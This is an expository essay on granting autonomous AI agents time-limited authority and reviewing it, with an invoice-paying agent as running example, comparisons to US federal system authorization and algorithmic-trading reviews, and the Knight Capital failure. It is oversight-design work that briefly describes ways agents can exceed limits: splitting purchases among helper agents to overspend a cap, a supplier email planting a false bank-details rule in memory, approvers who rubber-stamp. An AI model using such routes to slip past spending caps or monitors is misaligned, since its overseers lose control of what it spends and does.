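# Time-limited authorization of autonomous AI systems and the yearly review that renews it

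## What expires and what is renewed

An organization that uses time-limited authorization allows an autonomous AI system to do a certain kind of work for a fixed period. The permission then expires unless someone reviews the system's performance and decides to renew it.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its invoices. An AI agent is a program, built around one or more AI models, that can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email, a database or a bank's payment interface. This one reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and sends the money. Somebody has to authorize the agent before it pays anyone. An authorization is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a system may act within a stated scope, and its term is the period for which that decision holds.

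The record needs an owner. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues say that at least one human entity, which can be a corporation, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. A renewal needs a particular person, not just a corporation, because someone has to gather the evidence and ask for the extension.

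Scope is the longest part of the record. It covers the tasks, tools, data, places and limits within which the agent may act. For an invoice agent, this includes which suppliers it may pay, from which account and up to what amount, and which records it may read but not alter. Limits on amounts are easy to get wrong. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. An invoice agent that splits a payment run among helper agents could overspend in the same way. The cap therefore has to apply to the helpers' total spending, and the software has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, or two helpers can claim the same money.

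The record also states the agent's autonomy level (how much it may do before a person approves), the conditions on which the permission depends, and the end date. Shavit and colleagues give a large irreversible payment as an example of an action that a user should approve personally. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would cap transaction values and require oversight for any agent that has not yet earned trust.

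### Expiry, revocation, suspension

An authorization expires on its end date without anyone having to decide to end it or find fault with the agent. Revocation ends it early and requires a reason and someone with the power to revoke. Software can also do this. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's credentials when its reputation score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour. Suspension is temporary. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the finance director might suspend it until someone has found the cause, then let it resume under the same authorization. The record should show whether the term keeps running during the suspension. Renewal is a new decision, based on evidence from the term that is ending, and it can narrow the scope or add conditions.

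Ending an agent's permission does not return money it has already transferred, and it may be unclear whether a transfer went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of any request whose outcome is still unknown, along with the authorization under which the agent submitted it, so that later decisions can account for effects that may already have occurred.

The default at expiry, meaning what happens if the date arrives and nobody has acted, determines who has to argue their case. Shavit and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys an agent can make it "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorizes it. Under that rule, permission ends unless someone renews it, so an operator who wants to continue must justify doing so. If permission instead renews automatically, a critic must make the case for stopping, usually with records that the operator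 holds. The critic must also overcome habit. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns, as Fintech News Singapore reports, that users may over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past. People may therefore see no need to discuss whether to renew those systems.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an agent by default makes it less useful. If the invoice agent stops, payments will be late and suppliers will be angry. A reviewer who faces that on the last day of the term will be inclined to sign the renewal, so the default works only if the company can pay its bills without the agent for a while. A softer default would let the agent keep preparing payments after the end date while a person approves each one. That is possible only if somebody has set the agent's level of autonomy separately from everything else about it.

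### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, can be set separately. They illustrate this with five versions of an example agent that differ only in the user's role. Every version has the same model, which can operate a computer through its screen, and the same tools for navigating interfaces, browsing, running code and writing documents. Each shares the same computer with the user and receives the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. For the invoice agent, their levels would be roughly as follows.

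| Level | The user's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and makes the decisions | Finds a purchase order or drafts a payment when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time | Matches routine invoices while the clerk deals with disputed ones |
| 3 | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback, but may have no way to take over directly | Plans the payment run and asks the clerk which suppliers matter most |
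| 4 | Approver: responds only to blockers, requests for credentials and consequential actions | Pays alone, but asks before a large payment or one to a new account |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Pays everything and asks nobody |

Not everyone separates autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this scheme with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, who expect AI systems to reach higher levels of autonomy as they grow more capable. That may well be right as a forecast, but it would be a poor rule for renewals because every improvement in the model would then count as a reason to remove a human check.

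In some systems the level of autonomy is a setting. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatching with three levels (suggest, act on approval, act automatically) that the operator can choose for each agent and each class of situation. Irreversible actions go to a human dispatcher, but in the current prototype only the configuration guarantees this. Anyone who can edit the configuration can remove the safeguard, so an authorization has to specify who has that access.

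It also has to state the level for each task, because a product's name is a poor guide to it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that autonomy could vary greatly within one product, from level 1 in ordinary chat to levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode. On business platforms, the level differed between building an agent and running it, which bears directly on invoices. A company's staff configure the triggers and limits by hand while building the agent. Once deployed, it often runs at levels 3 to 5, set off by an event such as a new email, with no person involved while it works.

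Levels 4 and 5 can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the clerk approves every payment within seconds, an agent authorized at level 4 is operating close to level 5.

### The autonomy certificate

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes an autonomy certificate, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and the environment in which it works. A third party would issue the certificate to the developer. Possible issuers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and commercial firms.

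The developer would give the issuer a working agent, privately deployed for testing, and an "autonomy case" modeled on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. An autonomy case would argue instead that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private evaluations, then either grant the certificate or ask for a better agent or case.

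One of the essay's methods for measuring autonomy does not fit its own theory well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes a success threshold. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. But this largely measures what the agent can do unaided. A capable agent designed to ask before every payment might score as level 5 on this test, although the company runs it at level 4.

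The certificate would lapse when the specifications or the environment changed. Adding a tool that can alter a database would invalidate it, as would moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then repeat the procedure, which would be faster for a minor change. The proposal sets no calendar end date. At renewal, the developer would submit an updated agent and an updated case, but would not have to provide a record of what the agent did in use. The proposal also depends on somebody reporting the change, and with the invoice agent, the company rather than the developer may connect the new tool.

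### Reasons for a fixed term

A year after approval, the agent may no longer be the one that the company approved. The vendor may replace the underlying model, or someone may connect a new service. The agent may begin to delegate work to a helper, or to send payments that it previously only drafted. A line in a supplier's email may be stored in its memory as a standing rule about bank details. An administrator may turn off the second approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sorts such changes into six classes, all of which these examples cover. The move from drafting to sending is the easiest to miss, because every component of the software can stay identical while the consequences of the agent's next action grow.

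Their own remedy does not rely on dates. A grant fixes a ceiling B, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under it, and a list of the changes that the grant can survive. While the agent runs, the authority actually in force is

P = P_proposed ∩ B,

that is, whatever part of the proposed authority lies under the ceiling. Authority can shrink freely and can grow only on specified evidence. A change that is not on the list suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the effects would have stayed under the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can raise B. From this Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can carry its effects past what the user allowed, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do.

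That proviso is the best argument for keeping an end date as well. Rules that respond to a change work only if the change is detected, and Zhang and Zhang note that a tool can start calling a different remote service even though the tool itself has not changed. An end date applies even if nobody noticed the change. But a yearly date alone would leave a change made in the second week unexamined for eleven months, so a sensible authorization has both. The limit can also be a number of protected actions, as in Zhang and Zhang's formal model, which would bring a busy invoice agent up for review sooner than an idle one. They do not measure how often grants go stale in practice.

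The agent's surroundings also change as suppliers merge and fraudsters learn what it accepts. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents and found that a user's consent could outlive the context that had justified it. Permissions accumulate too. Somebody gives the agent access to a supplier's portal to settle one dispute, and nobody has a reason to remove it. Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions for routine, reversible work but would grant access in high-stakes domains only for the duration of the task. Writing the scope afresh at renewal, instead of extending the old one, forces somebody to justify keeping access to the portal.

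The first approval rested on tests, which are limited evidence of how an agent will perform in use. Shavit and colleagues note that agents carry out long sequences of actions, so rare errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. Tests also miss rare situations that come up in real work, and the buyer may have few test results. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. The index covers public documents up to the end of 2025, so some vendors may show customers more in private. Even so, a year of use may give a company its first substantial evidence about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

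Zhang and Zhang caution that success rates and execution histories often come from the same agent that stands to gain authority from them. These records can support a judgement that the agent is reliable, but they provide little evidence of whether it would resist an attacker, and they should never change the ceiling on its authority.

A year is not necessarily the right length for an authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people to reauthorize too often causes fatigue and blanket "remember my approval" grants, while asking too seldom leaves stale authority in place. Some would replace the end date with continuous authorization. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the aim as keeping an agent's authority justified by current evidence. Monitoring is necessary in any case, and the Australian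 Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, tells organizations to establish ongoing visibility and assurance. But monitoring alone does not require anyone to decide on a particular day whether a system should keep its authority.

### Months and minutes

Engineers also use "expiry" and "renewal" on a much smaller scale, for the permissions an agent needs to carry out individual actions. To make a payment, the invoice agent presents an access token, a digital credential that the bank's software accepts for perhaps a few minutes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission a limited lifetime of this kind and forbids an agent to pass on a permission that outlasts its own. An agent doing long-running work therefore renews its permissions repeatedly,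 and each renewal appears in the audit record.

A system running continuously on fifteen-minute tokens would renew them some 35,000 times a year, and no person would need to consider any of those renewals. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one and let a revocation take effect quickly, but their renewal doesn't show that the work should continue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a token can remain valid after the task is complete or expire halfway through it. The yearly authorization determines whether the software may keep issuing tokens at all, and a person makes that decision.

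People already make decisions like this, or similar ones, about government computer systems, trading algorithms, prescription software, driverless cars, police robots and the agents that AI developers run internally. The permissions differ in length and legal force, and some have no end date but can be withdrawn. We can compare them by asking what the reviewer examined, what evidence the reviewer used, who produced that evidence, and what the reviewer could decide other than yes or no.

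## US government computer systems: fixed terms against continuous authorization

Before a US federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to sign an authorization to operate, or ATO. For many years, an ATO expired after three years at most. Agencies can now drop the end date if they monitor the system closely enough. The current debate about how often to review AI agents repeats much of the debate that led to this change.

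The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The December 2018 revision of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* defines an ATO as a management decision in which the official explicitly accepts the system's risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. An ATO therefore records who accepted the remaining risk, but doesn't certify that the system is secure.

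### From the package to the signature

An agency that wanted to run an agent like the invoice payer would first draw the authorization boundary, which marks the components the decision covers. Separately authorized systems stay outside it, even if the agent connects to them. An AI agent's boundary could leave out a good deal, including the payment service and, if a vendor hosts it, the model. For shared and cloud services, NIST offers an "authorization to use". Under it, the agency's official relies on documents another organization has already assembled, accepts the risk for the agency's own data, and bears the same responsibility as an official who signs a full ATO.

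The authorizing official bases the decision on an authorization package, which contains at least an executive summary, a security plan, a privacy plan, assessments of the controls in both plans, and any plans of action and milestones. Controls are safeguards such as encryption or a second approval for large payments, and an assessor checks whether they exist and work. The plans of action list unfixed weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. NIST thus expects some systems to go into service with known faults, and the official has to decide whether the agency can accept those faults until they are fixed.

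The official can refuse authorization or grant it subject to terms and conditions. The decision document states those terms, the date the authorization ends, and any events that would reopen the decision early. The system's owner must comply with the terms, and the official must keep verifying that the owner does.

An agency that installs the same system at many sites can prepare a single package, called a type authorization, for all of them, though the official at each site still has to accept the risk of running it there. Forty offices could share a package for a payment agent when it first arrived. Once each office had connected its own tools and each agent had built up its own memory, the copies would differ and the shared package would describe none of them well. Several officials can also sign a joint authorization, which holds only as long as they all agree.

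### What reopens the decision

When the end date arrives, the authorization expires and the official must decide again. Events can force the same decision sooner. Each agency writes its own list of triggers, and NIST suggests including new information about a threat, a rise in deficiencies found by monitoring, a new mission, a change in the supply chain, and any significant change to the system or its surroundings. New software or hardware, new types of data, altered controls, a move to another building, and new laws can all be significant changes, but only if they are likely to affect security or privacy, which the agency judges by criteria it sets.

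NIST's list also includes a change of authorizing official. The new official has to review the current file and, if the risk is acceptable, sign for it personally. If not, the official can start a new authorization or impose new terms on the old one, but cannot extend the old end date. A company could apply the same rule to its AI agents, since the manager who approved an agent may have left before the agent's first year is up.

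Other parts of the framework fit agents less well. Replacing the underlying model would presumably count as a software upgrade, but NIST's list does not name a rewritten prompt or a false rule about bank details in the agent's memory, so an agency would have to add them. A larger gap is that the framework deals with security and privacy. An agent that leaks nothing and resists every intruder, but pays the wrong suppliers through poor judgement, might still pass reauthorization.

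Reauthorization can be as thorough as the first review or consist of a few updates to the plans and reports. NIST encourages agencies to reuse as much earlier material as possible to save time and money. That is reasonable for a system that has hardly changed, but it lets a renewal consist largely of last term's documents with a new signature. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a short review was justified or careless.

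### From three years to no end date

The three-year limit was in Circular A-130, the federal information systems policy of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. Under this limit, a system could change many times in three years while its paperwork stayed the same. An OMB memorandum, M-14-03, directed NIST to explain how agencies could authorize systems on an ongoing basis, and NIST published its *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* in June 2014. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported that the three-year requirement was by then 14 years old and that a number of agency technology and security chiefs had been slow to abandon it. OMB rewrote Circular A-130 in 2016 to favour ongoing authorization, and NIST incorporated its guidance into the 2018 framework.

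Before an agency can remove the end date from a system's authorization, NIST requires that the system already hold an authorization based on a complete review from scratch, and that the agency already monitor the system's controls rigorously enough and often enough. The official then signs a new decision document making clear that the old termination date no longer applies.

Automated tools supply much of the evidence from then on, and people assess manually where the tools have gaps. For systems whose failure would do moderate or severe harm, whoever produces and analyses the evidence must meet the agency's requirements for independence. NIST says agencies could start with low-impact systems or move a large system over one part at a time. It also warns that the change is impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring.

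Ongoing authorization still includes scheduled reviews. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, part of a company playbook, tells teams to get a signed memorandum that specifies an authorization frequency instead of a termination date. At each interval, the authorizing official reviews the evidence and decides whether the risk remains acceptable. A serious event also triggers an immediate review.

Moving to ongoing authorization removes the expiry date. A tool notifies the official when a review is due, but NIST's description of the process does not provide for the permission to lapse if the official ignores the notice. Each organization also decides how formally the official must acknowledge the risk. A busy official could therefore let a system run for years without seriously reconsidering it, even if the monitoring worked throughout.

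NIST still lets the official set a maximum period for an authorization if the monitoring is not comprehensive enough. The official may also need to formally reauthorize the system after a breach or a failure of the monitoring program. Reauthorization after a monitoring failure would be worth copying for AI agents, because if their logs stop arriving, the organization has lost the evidence that justified leaving out the end date.

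### Cloud services and the Defense Department

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the same process to cloud services so that many agencies can rely on one security package. Under its traditional route, an independent assessor tests a selection of the provider's controls every year, and the provider sends agencies monthly vulnerability scans and an updated list of open weaknesses. An official at each agency still has to judge whether the results are acceptable, because the yearly assessment does not renew an authorization by itself.

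In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a redesign that replaces much of the written description of controls with "key security indicators", which the provider's software is meant to check automatically and repeatedly. FedRAMP tried it first on low-impact services while the older route stayed open. The Defense Department announced a similar change in September 2025. Its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct is meant to replace a process that the department criticized for relying on static checklists, and it makes continuous monitoring central while a system is in operation.

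Both reforms suit facts that software can check. A program can confirm every hour that a database encrypts its records or that administrators use two-factor login. Such checks can't establish whether an agent should be able to pay suppliers at all, or whether its spending limit is still sensible. Someone has to answer those questions separately, and more frequent security data doesn't give anyone a reason to raise them.

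### Expired permissions, running systems

Fixed terms also have a poor record. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the personnel records of federal employees, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization in fiscal year 2014 had missed the deadline and were running without valid authorization. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting such systems down, but OPM kept them running. In April 2015, its chief information officer issued a memorandum extending every authorization that had expired or was due to expire through September 2016.

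That memorandum made the paperwork valid again without anyone having reviewed the systems. The audit shows that an expiry date has little effect when an agency cannot manage without the system and the people who missed the deadline can also extend it. OPM disclosed two large breaches in the same year, one of which exposed background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. The audit does not show that timely reviews would have kept the intruders out, since a system can hold a valid ATO and still be vulnerable.

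Officials can also bypass the process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP to authorize cloud services. One agency was using 90 services that had not gone through the program, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. Some of those services may have had an agency's own authorization, so the figures do not show how many ran with no authorization at all.

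These audits are several years old and concern conventional software. The weakness they found would be at least as serious with AI agents, because an employee can connect one to a mailbox or a database in minutes. A term can expire only if somebody recorded an authorization, so a yearly review has to begin with an inventory of the agents that are running.

### Yearly checks under the federal AI rules

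OMB has separate rules for AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it in operation and give affected people a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

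The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer can also determine that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact does not meet the definition. The yearly review requirement applies to these waivers and determinations, which the officer must track centrally and also revisit when circumstances change.

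The AI system itself has no yearly expiry date. An agency that follows all the minimum practices can keep a high-impact system running based on its monitoring, while an agency that skips a practice has to justify the omission again. This saves work and directs attention to missing safeguards, but it assumes that monitoring will reveal when a compliant system is no longer worth using.

### Authority that shrinks with its evidence

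Critics of fixed terms have a stronger case with AI agents than they had with federal databases, because an agent can change so quickly that evidence about it is out of date within a month.

Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, compares AI agents with trusted employees in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies give trusted employees wide powers for long periods, but supervisors watch those employees, professional duties bind them, and they can lose their jobs. Agents have no career to protect, and companies cannot assume that an agent will notice an exceptional case and hold back. Shajari therefore wants an agent's authority to depend at every moment on evidence that supports it.

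The design treats each piece of evidence *e*, such as a test result, as usable at time *t* only if it passes two checks:

χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ).

The first check is whether the evidence is still valid, and the second is whether it applies to the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims about the agent, for example that it can trade safely without supervision. A policy then converts those claims into specific powers, with limits such as a maximum order size or a requirement for human approval. These powers can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or company behind the agent.

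If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets and prices then begin to swing violently, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The claim that rested on them loses its support, so the policy might cut the agent's position limits, make it ask for approval or allow it only to recommend trades, even though nobody has changed the agent or found fault with it. If calm returns, or new tests cover the new conditions, the agent's authority can grow again up to the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang's scheme suspends a grant when the agent changes in a way the grant does not allow for, while Shajari's also responds when only the agent's environment has changed.

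Orders already in progress need separate treatment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a helper agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a delayed operation can outlive its approval. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority. For example, an order might receive approval under state 41, then wait in a queue while new evidence reduces the trading limit and advances the state to 42. The software at the final gateway then refuses the old order and can require a new authorization. A yearly review could not catch this kind of mismatch, which may last only a few seconds.

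Shajari tested the design in one simulated trading setting, with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The software reduced authority when evidence stopped applying, restored it later, left it unchanged after irrelevant changes and rejected out-of-date orders. This is evidence that the program follows its rules, but the tests did not measure whether real agents under such a system would cause less harm, or how often the system would restrict an agent needlessly. The design also works only when someone or something observes the relevant change, the same condition that limited Zhang and Zhang's proof.

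In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third for importance. A risk management framework for agents, including continuous monitoring, ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells agent monitoring tools and could profit from such recommendations, and that independent reviewers examined the work with this in mind.

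### The case for keeping a date

Continuous authorization applies rules that somebody has already written. In Shajari's design, the policy and the ceiling are inputs, and the software computes what they imply as the evidence changes. It cannot detect that the ceiling was too high from the start, or that the company no longer needs the agent. The invoice agent's leftover access to a supplier's portal could pass every automatic check until a yearly review required somebody to justify it.

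Checks on individual actions can also miss the actions' combined effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for deciding authorization at each use of a tool instead of granting broad trust in advance, but its review of 89 sources lists limits on accumulated actions among the main unresolved gaps. Shajari likewise leaves to future work the case in which several agents each stay within their authority but together produce an unsafe result. A person reviewing a year's payments together might notice that a supplier's many small invoices add up to a contract that should have gone to tender. Software could check for this pattern too, but only after somebody had thought of it.

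The usual reply is to hold human reviews more often, but that brings back the problem of tired reviewers. An organization that doubled its reviews could end up with less scrutiny than before.

### How long the interval should be

A simple model shows what the right interval depends on. Suppose that a review costs *c*, and that harmful changes arise λ times a year. Monitoring catches a fraction *p* of them at once. Each of the others does damage at a rate of *h* a year until the next review finds it. If reviews take place every *T* years, a missed change waits *T*/2 on average, so the total yearly cost is

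c/T + λ(1 − p)hT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λ(1 − p)h)).

If a review costs $5,000 and four harmful changes arise each year, each causing damage at a rate of $40,000 a year, an organization without monitoring should review every three months. With monitoring that catches nine changes in ten, the best interval is about nine and a half months. Better monitoring justifies a longer term, but not the removal of the term unless it misses nothing. This fits NIST's rule that an official can set a maximum period when monitoring is incomplete.

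The model overstates the value of reviews because it assumes each one finds every problem. If reviewers miss more when they are tired, very short intervals help less than the formula implies. The model also assumes damage builds up gradually. When an agent can do all the harm in one irreversible payment, no review schedule will help much, and the agent needs a person's approval before it acts.

A paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes yearly review for agents at the lowest levels of autonomy and weekly review for those with high autonomy. The paper was written with the help of AI and is not an adopted standard, so it carries much less weight than NIST's framework. Reviewing more autonomous agents more often is sensible, since an agent that acts without approval can do more damage before anyone notices.

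The size of the step from yearly to weekly reviews is harder to defend. In the model above, the best interval shrinks only with the square root of the expected damage, so weekly reviews would make sense if the damage were about 2,700 times greater, or if each review were far cheaper. A company with 40 highly autonomous agents would need 2,080 reviews a year, or eight every working day. Nobody could examine a full authorization package at that pace. The weekly review would have to be a quick look at a monitoring summary, which is close to what a federal official does under ongoing authorization. The company would still need a slower review to reconsider the agent's purpose and limits.

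## Automated trading: the yearly validation and the Knight Capital failure

The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States already requires trading firms to review their automated trading at least once a year. Their software can decide on its own whether, when and at what price to buy or sell, and it can send thousands of orders in the time a trader takes to read one. Its permission to trade doesn't expire at the end of the year, though. The software keeps trading during the review, and it doesn't have to stop if the firm breaks the law by missing the review.

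EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines even one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. This applies even if a trader approves each order, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The briefing is non-binding guidance for the national regulators that supervise trading firms. Under a similar rule for payments, an invoice agent at level 4, which asks before making large payments, would need the same review as one at level 5.

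### The European self-assessment

The yearly duty comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. Article 9 requires a firm to assess itself every year and issue a validation report, which has to cover:

- its trading systems, algorithms and strategies
- its arrangements for governance, accountability and approval
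- its plans for keeping the business going through a disruption
- its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU investment law that sets the basic duties for algorithmic trading

The firm's risk management function writes the report with help from staff who have the technical knowledge, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The firm's internal audit department, if it has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The traders who profit from the algorithms therefore don't write the report, although everyone involved still works for the firm.

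The firm must remedy every deficiency identified in the report. Article 9 sets no deadline and does not require the firm to restrict the algorithm in the meantime.

ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each one and give their reasons. If a firm has left out a required order check because it considers the check irrelevant, ESMA expects it to justify the omission in the self-assessment. The firm therefore has to justify the omission again every year, much as US agencies must revisit their waivers under the federal AI rules.

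### A stress test based on the firm's own records

Article 10 adds a stress test to the yearly self-assessment. The firm has to show that its trading systems, and the controls around them, can withstand

test load = 2 × the highest load of the previous six months.

The firm tests its systems at twice their recorded peak, once for messages sent and received and once for trading volume, in a setting where the test cannot disturb live trading. If its records show a peak of 30 million messages in a day, it tests with 60 million. ESMA considers the message test fairly simple. Testing trades is harder because the firm has to simulate everything from generating an order to processing the completed trade, so ESMA asks only for a reasonable level of assurance.

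Because the test load is based on the records, a firm cannot choose an easy test, and a growing business faces a harder one each year. But the six-month window ignores half of the year, so a firm that tests in December can leave out a market panic in March. Article 10 also does not specify whether to measure the peak by the day or by the second, and a system that can handle twice the load of its busiest day may still fail under twice the load of its busiest second.

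A company could use its payment log to set a similar test for an invoice agent. The test would show whether the agent and its checks keep up when twice as many invoices arrive, but not whether the agent pays the right suppliers.

Between yearly reviews, Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change to the live trading systems before the firm makes it. A bigger change needs a deeper review. The firm also needs procedures for telling traders, compliance staff and risk managers when a system's functions change.

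### The American review and the chief executive's signature

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Paragraph (e) of the rule, announced in the Federal Register notice *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires a broker to review its market access business at least once a year to make sure that its risk controls and supervisory procedures are effective overall. The broker must follow written procedures and document the review. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review has taken place.

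The American review concentrates on the controls around the trading, while the European one also covers the algorithms. The US rule partly makes up for this by requiring one identifiable person to sign. The value of that signature depends on the work behind it, and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as its basis in *Market Access Rule*. The SEC estimates that each of about 500 brokers spends 160 hours a year, or about four weeks of one person's time, complying with the whole rule, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

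### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. It completed its first yearly certification under the rule in March 2012. On 1 August 2012, its software lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the loss. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

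The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without limit if it was switched on again.

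In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for retail investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old code at the same time. It installed the new version in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the error.

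Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

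Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. The tool also did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

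Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it did not own them and would have to buy them later. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, and required it to hire an independent consultant.

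### Why Knight's review failed

The SEC found both the review and the certificate inadequate. Knight's compliance department had first discussed the controls with business and technology staff, and they concluded that Knight complied with the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, or whether Knight needed additional controls. The later periodic reviews had the same gap and did not examine how Knight installed new code or the unused code on its servers.

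The reviewers also lacked an accurate description of what they were reviewing. Knight's written account of its controls at first omitted the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. A revised draft in January 2012 still omitted the desk that ran its lead market making (continuously quoting prices at which it would buy or sell), and Knight did not add that desk until July 2012. Staff spent much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate anything. The chief executive knew that revisions were still under way when he signed the certificate in March.

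Knight's written review procedures were unclear as well. Some staff thought certain procedures required them to evaluate a control, while others thought they only had to confirm that it existed. The procedure for testing whether the controls were reasonable did not cover those that reject duplicate orders or those that reject orders that would take the whole firm over its capital limit. A senior member of each business unit had to approve the reviewers' work on that unit, which gave the people under review a say in the result. The SEC did not list this arrangement among its reasons.

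An earlier accident should have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, Knight's market-making desk left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized Knight for making only changes that would prevent the same accident.

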